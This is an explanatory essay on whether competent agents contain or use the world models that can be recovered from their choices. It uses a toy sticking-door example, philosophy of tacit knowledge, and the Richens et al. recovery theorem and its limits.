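# Does an agent contain or use the world model that can be recovered from its policy?

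## Agents, policies and models of the environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. A world model predicts how those surroundings will respond when the agent acts. The idea predates the field. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the phrase to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Engineers have since built many agents around an explicit world model and many others without one. Agents without one also do well across a wide range of tasks, so researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model.

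*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who gives a sufficiently competent agent enough goals can compute, from its choices alone, an approximation of how its environment works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Both proofs are about behaviour. Whether they also show that agents contain models, as the titles state, depends on what it takes for an agent to have a model, and that question is hard even in a very small environment.

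### A door

Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its states, the actions available to the agent, and a transition function. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability, usually written P(s′ | s, a), that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached s.

In a simple example, a door is either shut or open, and an agent can push or pull it. Pushing the door when it is shut opens it with probability 0.7; otherwise it sticks and stays shut. Pulling the door when it is open shuts it. Pushing an open door or pulling a shut one changes nothing.

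| Door now | Action | Chance that it is open next | Chance that it is shut next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut | Push | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shut | Pull | 0 | 1 |
| Open | Push | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Pull | 0 | 1 |

Those four rows describe all of the door's dynamics, and only one of them involves chance. This toy example meets every condition that the 2025 theorem places on an environment. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities stay fixed over time, and the agent can get from either state to the other. The agent can also always see whether the door is open.

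### Goals and policies

Richens and colleagues build their goals from simple parts. A basic goal is for certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of basic goals requires the agent to achieve them in order. An either-or goal offers several sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on facts about the environment, such as how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

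The door allows the same kind of choice. Suppose it is open and someone gives the agent this goal: either push now and then have the next two pushes against the shut door both succeed, or pull now and then have at least one of those two pushes fail. Two successes have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one failure has probability 0.51, and the best opening action is to pull. If the goal depends on only one push against the shut door, success has probability 0.7 and failure 0.3, so the best opening action is to push. If the door yielded to 80% of pushes, two successes would have probability 0.64, and pushing would be the best opening action for both goals.

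Many goals are less sensitive than this. If the goal is only to get a shut door open eventually, an agent that keeps pushing will succeed whether each push has a 70% or a 0.1% chance of working.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for each situation. The situation has to include the history of states and actions so far, because the present state can leave out something that matters to the goal. For example, the door looks the same after one failed push as it did before, but an agent that bet on a failure has already won. A policy is goal-conditioned if the action depends on a goal that someone sets as well as on the history, and an agent that follows such a policy is also called goal-conditioned. Richens and colleagues assume that the policy always gives the same action for the same history and goal, while Cifuentes also allows policies that give a probability for each action.

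A policy in this sense is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so one program might produce it by a long search and another by looking up entries in a list. Two agents that choose the same action for every history and goal are behaviourally equivalent, even if their internal computations differ.

### Predicting the door and registering it

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function in which every probability is within some margin ε of the true one. A model that gave the sticking door a 0.65 chance of opening, and had the other three rows right, would have ε = 0.05. The definition is informative only when ε is small, because any guess counts as a model with ε = 1. The model only has to predict one step ahead, because an agent or an observer can chain its predictions, as we did when we used one row of the table twice to get the 0.49 above.

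A record of the current state differs from a model of the environment. If a switch in the door frame lights a lamp whenever the door is open, the lamp shows the door's current state but not what a push would do. A slip of paper giving 0.7 as the probability that a push works has the opposite limitation, since nobody could tell from it whether the door is open now.

A robotics exercise, the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, involves both kinds of information and a very similar door. The robot's camera is unreliable. It reports an open door as open 60% of the time and a shut door as shut 80% of the time. A push opens a shut door with probability 0.8. The robot starts with even odds on the door's state, does nothing, and gets the report "open", which raises the chance that the door is open to 0.75. This step uses the camera's error rates and the fact that doing nothing leaves the door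 unchanged. Then the robot pushes. Before the camera reports again, the chance rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, and this increase comes entirely from the dynamics. A model of the dynamics can therefore improve an estimate of the state, but a robot could know its camera's error rates without knowing what pushing does. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls these two operations "state estimation" and "state transition".

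Researchers use "world model" for either a representation of the environment's current state or a predictor of its dynamics, including the effects of actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria for finding a world model inside a neural network. They deliberately require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks the robot's position on a floor plan. Richens and colleagues use the term only for a predictor of dynamics, as is usual in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The vacuum cleaner's network could therefore meet the first paper's criteria without containing anything that predicts the result of a left turn.

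The term "world model" is now used well beyond these two senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates models valued for understanding the present from models valued for predicting the future. World Labs, a company that builds three-dimensional virtual scenes, sorts world models into renderers, which output images, simulators, which output states, and planners, which output actions. If anything that turns observations and goals into actions is a world model, then every goal-conditioned agent has one by definition. The theorem concerns models of dynamics, and the definition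 of such a model does not settle whether an agent contains or uses one.

### Planning, and doing without it

Planning means predicting the results of several courses of action and comparing them to choose an action. The arithmetic on the two-push bet was an example of planning. Model-based agents plan using a model to make the predictions. Model-free agents, as Zhu describes them, learn from experience without explicitly building a predictive model of the dynamics. Some learn which action to take in each situation. Others learn values, which estimate how well things will go from a given situation onward, and take the action with the highest value.

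An agent can use a model to pursue goals it has never been set before. Four rows of probabilities are enough to work out the best action for any goal about the door, with no further practice. However, errors in the model carry over into the agent's choices. An agent that had recorded the chance of success as 0.71 instead of 0.7 would calculate the chance of two successes as 0.504 instead of 0.49, and would wrongly bet on them. This mistake matters little, since the agent would win 49% of the time instead of 51%. Over long sequences, small errors compound. Model-free methods avoid that particular problem because they don't make these predictions.

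Both labels describe how engineers designed an agent, which doesn't settle what it learned in training. Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks trained by model-free methods still develop implicit world models, and Zhu remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. "Implicitly" is vague and can describe several quite different situations, as the example of three agents at the same door shows.

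### Three agents with one policy

The planner stores the four rows of the door's dynamics, including 0.7, and a procedure for calculating probabilities. When given the two-push bet, it multiplies 0.7 by 0.7, compares 0.49 with 0.51, and pulls.

The table is a list of answers that an engineer wrote after measuring the door and working out the best action for each goal and situation. One row can cover many histories, because the best action depends only on the door's present state and what remains of the goal. Given the same bet, the agent finds the row for it, reads "pull", and pulls. It does no arithmetic, and the table doesn't contain the number 0.7. The table would be impractically long for goals of any complexity, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, by Cifuentes's count. It has to stop at some maximum depth, so the comparison covers goals only up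 to that depth for all three agents.

The learner began with no answers and no model. It practised each goal repeatedly on the real door, keeping an estimate of the chance of success for every combination of situation, goal and action, and adjusting that estimate after each attempt. For the two-push bet, its estimates have settled near 0.51 for pulling and 0.49 for pushing, so it pulls. It reached those figures by trial and error, without multiplying probabilities. It takes roughly five thousand attempts at each action to distinguish such a small difference from chance variation. Some of its other estimates have settled near 0.7, including the one for pushing a shut door when the goal is to have it open at the next step. Nothing in the learner marks that figure as a fact about the door rather than a score for one action under one goal.

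Suppose the planner, the table and the learner always make the best choice and break ties between equally good actions in the same way. Then they have the same policy, which makes them behaviourally equivalent. The procedure Richens and colleagues use to recover the dynamics takes only the agent's policy as input, so it gives the same estimate for all three, close to 0.7 if the goals are deep enough.

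So all three agents yield the same recovered model, but it is unclear which of them has a model of the door. If all three do, then a list of actions, compiled by an engineer and consulted row by row, has a model in the same sense as a program that stores the door's probabilities and calculates with them. If only the planner does, then having a model depends on a difference that no goal could reveal, since the three agents respond to every goal alike. The learner fits neither answer well, because it stores numbers that depend on the dynamics, a few of which equal the probability in question, but never uses any of them to predict what the door will do.

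## Fitting a model, storing it and being guided by it

"Having a model" can mean at least four things, and whether the planner, the table and the learner have a model of the door depends on which is meant.

An attributed model is one that an observer can use to describe an agent consistently, whatever is inside the agent. Suppose a motor pushes at the door without stopping. An observer can describe the motor as trying to open the door and expecting each push to work 70% of the time. The motor's behavior fits this description, but it would fit an expectation of 0.1% equally well.

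A recoverable model is one that an observer can compute from an agent's choices, given stated assumptions about the agent's goals and competence. Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently competent agents have one. The motor has none, because it would push a stiffer door in the same way.

An encoded model is one that someone can read from an agent's internal states or parameters by a fixed, simple procedure. The planner is the easiest case, because anyone can read the door's four rows directly from its memory.

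A used model is an encoded model that helps cause the agent's actions, so that changing the model changes the actions to suit the new dynamics. If someone overwrites the planner's 0.7 with 0.8, the planner starts betting on two successful pushes, which is the right bet for a door that opens on 80% of pushes.

### Which senses imply which

A model that an agent uses is, by definition, encoded in the agent. An observer can also attribute the model to the agent, at least for the goals on which the agent uses it, because the agent then makes the choices that follow from the model. The same is true of a recoverable model. If the assumptions behind the recovery hold, the agent pursues its goals competently in an environment that the model approximates, so an observer can describe the agent as acting on that model, to within the model's error.

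None of the other implications holds. A few odd agents at the door supply the counterexamples.

| Agent | Attributed | Recoverable | Encoded | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor that always pushes, with the goal of getting the door open | Yes | No | No | No |
| The table | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| The table, with the door's dynamics written inside its cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
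| Motor that always pushes, whatever its goal, with the dynamics written inside its casing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planner that only ever gets the two-push bet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that gets every goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The motor with the dynamics in its casing pushes even when its goal is to shut an open door. No agent acting on those probabilities would do that, so an observer cannot attribute the model in the casing to the motor. The planner that only gets the two-push bet always pulls. From this, an observer can infer only that the planner's probability of a successful push is below about 0.71, the point at which two successes become the better bet. The planner uses this probability in every choice, but it would behave the same way if the probability were 0.2.

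It is arguable whether the table stores a model, because someone could run the recovery procedure on its rows instead of its behaviour and get 0.7. Whether that counts as reading a model or deriving one depends on how much work the reader is allowed to do.

### Two grammars for the same English

Philosophers of language had a similar argument about grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

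For Quine, behavior fits a rule if the rule truly describes it, and is guided by a rule if the rule helps cause it. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, who fits equations that she need not know. Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed something in between. Native speakers can't state the rules of English, but on Chomsky's view they have one particular system of rules implicitly in mind. So if two grammars allow the same sentences, one can still be right and the other wrong. Quine allowed that this might be true and asked what could count as evidence for it. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed can't distinguish the two grammars, because both fit all of them. Suppose one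 grammar divides a string ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking speakers which division is correct is circular, because the linguist has no test for what the question means. If there is a difference, it has to appear in some other disposition, such as a readiness to accept some transformations or inferences but not others.

Chomsky replied that this is normal in science, since every theory about something hidden goes beyond the data. A linguist can choose between two grammars using any kind of evidence, including how children learn and what other languages are like. Chomsky had already taken this line in 1965, in a passage that treats the systems underlying behaviour as part of what linguists study (quoted in Slezak, 2007, *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*).

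An article in The New York Review of Books gives an example of the evidence Chomsky's approach relies on. English speakers shorten "Who do you want to meet?" to "Who do you wanna meet?", but they don't shorten "Who do you want to meet Bill?" in the same way. Chomsky's explanation is that "who" has left an unspoken trace between "want" and "to" in the second question, and the trace blocks the contraction. A follower of Quine could answer that any equivalent grammar must also forbid the bad contraction, if only by listing it as an exception. The speakers' judgement would then fit both grammars, and the only reason to prefer the trace theory would be that it explains more. The dispute is over whether better explanation is evidence about what is in the speaker's head. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, and argues against that consensus.

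### Learning, breakdown and revision

The philosopher Gareth Evans found a way to give Quine's question a testable answer. Wright (1986) sets out the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory states the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has twenty-one axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

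Evans proposed to treat each theory as a claim about causes. If the list is right, a speaker has a hundred separate internal states, one behind each sentence. If the compositional theory is right, the speaker has twenty, two of them contribute to the understanding of any given sentence, and each contributes to ten sentences. (Wright points out that this leaves the combining rule without a state of its own. The planner is similar, since its procedure for calculating is separate from the four rows that make up its model.)

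A speaker with twenty states should understand a new sentence after meeting its name and its predicate in other sentences. If illness or forgetting makes the speaker stop understanding one sentence, they should tend to stop understanding others with the same name or predicate. We have no reason to expect either pattern in a speaker with a hundred separate states.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, noticed that breakdown can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells the counterexample. A speaker stores a hundred separate meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. When a supply fails, the speaker loses groups of sentences, just as someone would who had forgotten a name or a predicate. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells store. Davies therefore added a test of revision, which is whether a speaker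 who changes her mind about one sentence containing a certain name also changes her interpretations of the other nine sentences with that name to match.

According to *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994), Davies's account credits people with tacit knowledge of a theory if they have a separate internal element for each of its propositions, and the causal relations among these elements mirror the logical relations among the propositions. Heal drew the surprising consequence that people who could carry a spare heart around and experiment on it to predict what other hearts will do would count as having a tacit theory of hearts, because each feature of the spare heart would affect a whole class of their predictions. By the same reasoning, an agent that carries a miniature door with an equally sticky hinge, and tries it out before betting, uses a model of the door. The number 0.7 appears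 nowhere inside the agent, but anyone can estimate it by pushing the miniature a few hundred times and counting.

Wright objected that patterns of learning and loss show less than Evans thought. Someone could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single brain state is involved in every sentence with a given name. This would explain the data without implying that the state has anything to do with meaning. Similarly, one could grant that a single state of the planner governs many choices and still ask what makes that state about the door. The answer depends on when an internal state counts as a representation, but the planner and the table differ causally either way.

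Evans did not regard tacit knowledge as belief. A rat that avoids a food which once made it sick has a disposition only to avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it away from the family, or take small doses to build up resistance. Evans thought tacit knowledge of a grammar is more like the rat's disposition, because people use it only for speaking and understanding. The planner's 0.7 is closer to the person's belief, since the planner can use it for any goal that someone sets, including keeping the door shut.

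### The queen that comes out early

Quine's notion of fitting also has a counterpart in computing. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer says of a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description is useful because an opponent who believes it can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. However, nothing in the program corresponds to that thought. The observer attributes a goal rather than a model of an environment, but the gap between the description and the program's contents is the same.

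Cummins suggests how such a habit could arise. Suppose the program starts with its lowest-rated pieces and considers a higher-rated one only when it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the middle of the game. Early on, few moves score well enough, so the program gets to the queen too soon. The tendency is real, but no single stored item causes it.

Cummins also separates representing a rule from merely executing it. A novice at appliance repair knows that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that the plug is worth checking. An expert follows the rule that if the appliance won't start, check the plug. The expert is faster and makes different kinds of mistakes. The novice reasons from a fact about appliances, which is the kind of thing the planner's 0.7 is, while the expert follows a rule about what to do, like the rows of the table. Cummins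 argues that when a system executes a rule without representing it, the rule's presence shows what the programmer knew. In the table's case, the programmer was the engineer who measured the door.

### What counts as reading

"Encoded" means very little without a limit on the procedure that does the reading. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every simple computer program of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so we can label whatever conditions it passes through in the odd minutes "A" and those in the even minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the machine's whole sequence. Shagrir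 describes a similar claim by the philosopher John Searle, that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

The same trick works on the door agents. If the table's casing has 14 bolts, a decoder that divides the number of bolts by 20 "reads" 0.7 from it.

Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system must not only pass through the right sequence of states but also be such that it would have made the right transition from any other state or on any other input. The rock fails this test, but Chalmers found that some very simple devices pass it. One such device always outputs zero, records every input it receives, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Another machine tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero regardless. The first device's record is different for every history of inputs, so a mapping can pair each record with the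 state that the prime-tester would have reached. On this definition, the first device is running the prime-tester's program. Chalmers therefore required the system's internal state to have separate parts that can vary independently and that interact as the program's parts do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened and argues that any open system still reproduces the steps of a given run over a limited period.

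With the dull device, the mapping does all the testing for primes. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes this point with a list of consecutive whole numbers. Anyone can pair each step of a computation with a number on the list, but the pairing does nothing except list the steps.

This is why the definition of an encoded model requires a fixed and simple procedure. A fixed procedure has to give the right answer for other doors without adjustment. Counting bolts fails because a table made for an 80% door could also have 14 bolts. The procedure must be simple so that it doesn't do the agent's work or the observer's. In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed a way to measure this, on which information is more explicit the less computation a system needs to extract it. The numeral 5 is explicit. "The fifth root of 3125" represents the same number less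 explicitly, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" less explicitly still, except for someone who has memorised the powers of five.

Kirsh's strictest criterion was that extraction must take a constant amount of time, and critics objected that almost no sentence of ordinary language would then be explicit. *Explicitness With Psychological Ground* keeps the idea that explicitness comes in degrees, and adds a requirement about the structure of what is stored. Explicitness seems to come in degrees in the door example too. The planner's 0.7 can be looked up directly, while recovering it from the table requires comparing the entries for many different bets. So the table encodes the door's dynamics weakly at best.

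Kirsh's measure concerns the work the system itself must do. Researchers who study neural networks often measure instead how easily an outsider can read a quantity, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. The two measures can differ completely, because if the dynamics were written inside the table's cover, an engineer could open it and read them, but the agent would have no way to access them.

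### Changing 0.7 to 0.2

Suppose the door's hinge rusts, so that a push now works only 20% of the time. In Evans's and Davies's test, we ask what must change inside each agent for its choices to be right again.

In the planner, someone has to change one row, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8, and all its choices then adjust. On the one-push bet it switches from push to pull, because failure now has probability 0.8. On the two-push bet it still pulls, but its chance of winning rises from 51% to 96%. If someone deletes the row instead, the planner can no longer handle any goal that depends on pushing a shut door, but it can still shut an open one.

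With the table, the engineer has to work out the answers again and rewrite every row where the best action has changed. The row for the two-push bet can stay, but the row for the one-push bet has to change. So does the row for a bet that at least two pushes out of three will succeed, since the chance of that drops from 78% to 10%. Correcting one of these rows doesn't correct the other. If a page is lost, the agent loses only the answers for the goals on that page.

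The learner can adapt to the rusty door through practice, without editing, but it has to practise each goal again because each of its estimates changes separately. Its estimates for the goal of having the door open at the next step, which include the 0.7, match all four rows of the door's dynamics. Anyone can look them up, and the same method works on a learner trained at any other door, so the learner encodes a model. But if someone overwrites that 0.7 with 0.2, the learner's behaviour doesn't change. It still pushes when the goal is to have the door open next, because pulling scores 0, and it still pushes on the one-push bet, because that bet has its own estimates. The planner therefore uses its model, the learner encodes one without using it as a model, and the table has one that is recoverable but hardly encoded.

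The blog post that retells Davies's counterexample considers whether revision could mislead as breakdown did. An engineer could make a hundred tables, one for each whole percentage, and add a dial that selects which one the agent consults. Turning the dial from 70 to 20 corrects every answer at once. The dial is easy to read and governs the agent's choices just as the planner's number does, so by the definition above this agent uses a model of how the door responds to a push. It does no arithmetic and never compares the predicted results of different actions, which means an agent can use a model without planning.

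## How a model is recovered from choices, and what that proves

The procedure that computes the same model from the planner, the table and the learner comes from the proof of the theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. A later version of the paper changed "need" in the title to "contain". In the procedure, an observer offers the agent a series of bets about a single transition and notes where the agent changes sides.

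### Ten tries at the door

Suppose the door starts open and the observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can pull first and then have at most r of the next ten pushes against the shut door succeed, or push first and then have more than r succeed. The opening action is not one of the ten tries, because only a push against a shut door counts. It only commits the agent to one of the two outcomes. From then on the agent pushes the door when it is shut and pulls it when it is open until it has had ten tries, and chance determines how many succeed.

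The number of successes follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and probability 0.7.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best opening action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Push |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Push |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Pull |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Pull |

The observer raises r one step at a time and looks only at the agent's first action. A perfect agent pushes for every r up to 6 and switches to pulling at r = 7. The observer subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

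This estimate is coarse, because a perfect agent would also switch at 7 if the door opened on any proportion of pushes between about 0.645 and 0.741. With a hundred tries, a perfect agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Only doors that open on a proportion of pushes between about 0.694 and 0.704 share that switching point. An engineer writing a flawless table for hundred-try bets would therefore have to know how often the door opens to within about one percentage point.

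To recover the whole transition function, the observer repeats the exercise for every combination of state, action and next state, of which the door has eight. The observer can find each switching point in about four questions by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, instead of trying every r.

### The theorem and its error bound

Richens and colleagues state the theorem for environments that meet the same conditions as the door, for agents that see the state and never randomize, and for all either-or goals up to some depth n. A bet on ten tries has depth 21, because the opening action counts as one step and each try counts as two.

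Competence has a precise meaning here. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n and from every starting state, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve. The theorem is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and the sticking door, the bound is 0.145 with ten tries and 0.046 with a hundred. The estimate behind this general bound leaves out the half, which gives 7/10 and happens to be exact for this door. The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen. If the agent is nearly perfect and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the bound, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

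An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its error is limited. For example, an agent with δ = 0.4 must always have at least 60% of the best available chance. At r = 7 the worse side wins with probability 0.38, which is 62% of the better side's 0.62, so the agent may wrongly push there and switch only at 8. At r = 6 the worse side has only 54% of the better side's chance, so the agent has to push. The estimate is therefore 0.65 or 0.75. Even an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best chance gives an estimate within 0.145 of the true value if the bets involve a hundred tries. Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that the result covers "even agents that usually fail".

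Most of the proof shows that nothing else about the environment affects the odds. The goals have no deadline and every state is reachable, so an agent that keeps trying gets back to the shut door after each try with probability 1, even if its route through a large building includes corridors where outcomes are also uncertain. The proof calculates the best chance of success when an imaginary action can return the agent to the test state at once, then shows that a real policy without that action does equally well.

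### What the observer supplies

The policy alone does not yield a model. The observer also supplies the goals, the states and the premise that the agent is competent.

The goals matter because the observer treats each choice as an attempt to win a particular bet. An agent that pushes at r = 7 may have recorded the door's probability as 0.8, or it may have recorded 0.7 and also value pushing for its own sake. Levine notes that an observer cannot, even in principle, recover both a goal and a model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs fit the same behaviour.

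The observer also chooses the model's states. If the observer asks only about "open" and "shut", the recovered model has two states, even if the agent's own program sorts situations by the angle of the hinge.

Competence is the most demanding of these assumptions, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to be careful with it. The paper shows that a suboptimal agent that chooses using only the current state and the goal cannot keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 at every depth. For example, the planner that stores 0.71 instead of 0.7 is indistinguishable from a perfect agent on ten-try bets. On ten thousand tries, it would bet on more than 7,050 successes and win about 14% of the time, when the other side wins 86%. An observer therefore can't drive the error in the recovered model to zero by giving an imperfect agent longer and longer bets.

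When an agent fails on a set of goals, someone can provably construct a wrong model of the environment under which the same policy counts as competent. So we cannot tell from the policy whether a door opens 71% of the time and the agent is right about it, or opens 70% of the time and the agent is slightly wrong.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to certify competence one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. This gives a tighter bound, roughly 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. Certification, however, requires the transition's true probability or a good independent estimate of it. They correctly stress that the recovered estimate still comes only from the agent's choices, but an observer who can certify it already knows the probability, at least approximately. Letting the agent play out its bets has the same drawback. If its side wins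 more than half the time, it chose well, but anyone who watches hundreds of pushes could count how many succeed.

The theorem also requires the agent to be good at these bets. The proof uses only the agent's first action on them, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that is very good at getting through doors but bad at betting on them.

### Recovering the agent's own number

Richens and colleagues describe a variant that drops the assumption about the real door. It assumes instead that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to some model M, whether or not M is accurate. The same procedure then returns M, with the same error bound. For the planner that stores 0.71, it returns a value close to 0.71 if the bets are long enough. This result is more useful for finding out where an agent is mistaken.

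They describe the changed premise as assuming that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it. The mathematics needs only some M under which the choices come out nearly best, and a table meets that condition. If the engineer mismeasured the door as 0.71 and compiled the table from that figure, the procedure returns 0.71. The variant shows that an observer can compute a model they could already attribute to the agent. It doesn't show where, or whether, the agent stores that model.

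### Agents with only immediate goals

The procedure has to use goals that extend over several steps, as a second theorem shows. Richens and colleagues consider agents that are perfect at every goal they must achieve at the next step, and only at those. They prove that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability.

The perfect agent of this sort pushes the door when the goal is to have it open next and pulls when the goal is to have it shut next. It does so whether a push opens a shut door 70% of the time or 0.1% of the time. Its choices show only that pushing opens a shut door at least as often as pulling does. They don't limit either probability separately, because if pushing and pulling had identical effects, every choice would be equally good whatever those effects were.

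A learner that practised only these immediate goals would learn an estimate near 0.7 for pushing a shut door when the goal is to have it open next. An engineer could read that number from the learner's memory, but no observer could recover it from the learner's choices. So the procedure can miss a model that an agent encodes, and it can also return a model that an agent doesn't encode.

### An experiment on agents that plan

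Richens and colleagues tested recovery on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them at depths from 10 to 600.

The experiment used simpler bets than the proof. At the door, the agent would choose between ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. Ten successes have probability 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027, so a perfect agent switches from the failures to the successes at k = 3. The observer solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)²·⁵, again using a half-step, and gets about 0.72. Each of these goals contains only two sequences, whereas "at most six successes in ten" covers 848 orders of success and failure. Cifuentes later proved that these simpler bets are enough to recover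 the model. The error falls in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original general bound.

The mean error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of training at depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps at the greatest depths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. Competence on average still seems to be enough to recover a model, at least in environments this small.

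Training mattered much more than depth. For the agents trained for 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the procedure was recovering the agents' own estimates, which were poor. Five hundred random steps over a hundred state-action pairs give about five tries of each. Ten thousand steps give about a hundred tries, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from a hundred tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained.

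Richens and colleagues built their agents with a model that could be read directly. Each agent counted the outcomes of its random moves, used the counts to estimate the transition function, and computed its choices from that estimate. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimate, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an observer can recover the model by asking the agent questions. It provides little evidence about agents in general, because all of these agents planned with an internal model from the start. Lu and colleagues also tested their method on agents that plan with a model built from counts.

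### Why recovery cannot settle what is inside

The argument that follows from all this has four premises.

1. The agent's policy is the procedure's only information about the agent. The goals, the states and the premise of competence come from the observer, and they stay the same whichever agent is at the door.
2. Behaviourally equivalent agents give the procedure the same policy, so it returns the same model for all of them.
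3. A result that would be the same for either of two agents is no evidence about anything on which those two agents differ.
4. The planner and the table are behaviourally equivalent, but only the planner uses the door's dynamics or stores them in a form that is simple to read.

So recovering a model from an agent's choices is no evidence that the agent uses a model, or that it stores one in a form that a simple procedure could read. The theorem covers every competent agent, including the table, so whatever the theorem proves must be true of the table.

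The fourth premise matters outside toy examples because engineers build systems that work differently inside but behave the same. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) compares two ways of training a robot to copy demonstrations. One system goes straight from what the robot has seen to an action. The other predicts what will happen next and then infers the action that would cause it. Used in the standard way, both reproduce the demonstrator's policy. This equivalence holds between the two classes of system when both receive the same history. Two particular networks of limited size may not match, and one design may represent a useful policy more compactly.

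A better objection is that competence at deep goals is good evidence of a planner, since nobody could write a long enough table for a realistic environment. This may well be true, but the inference rests on the agent's competence and on what people or training can feasibly build. Running the recovery procedure adds nothing to it. If someone argues that an agent is too small to hold such a table, their conclusion about its internals depends on a premise about size.

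The theorem still explains why no device as simple as the motor that always pushes could be competent at the ten-try bets. It also implies that if nobody can learn how an environment works, no training method, including model-free ones, will reliably produce an agent that succeeds at long sequences of goals there.

### "Contain", "need" and "informationally equivalent"

The words in the titles and the text claim more than this, or at least sound as if they do.

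"Contain" is accurate if it means that the policy determines the model. The lengths of a triangle's sides determine its area in the same way, but someone still has to calculate the area from them. Richens and colleagues add that an agent's internal activity must encode a world model, since the policy is a function of that activity. This shows that the internal activity determines the dynamics, but the table also determines them, and in both cases they may still be hard to read off.

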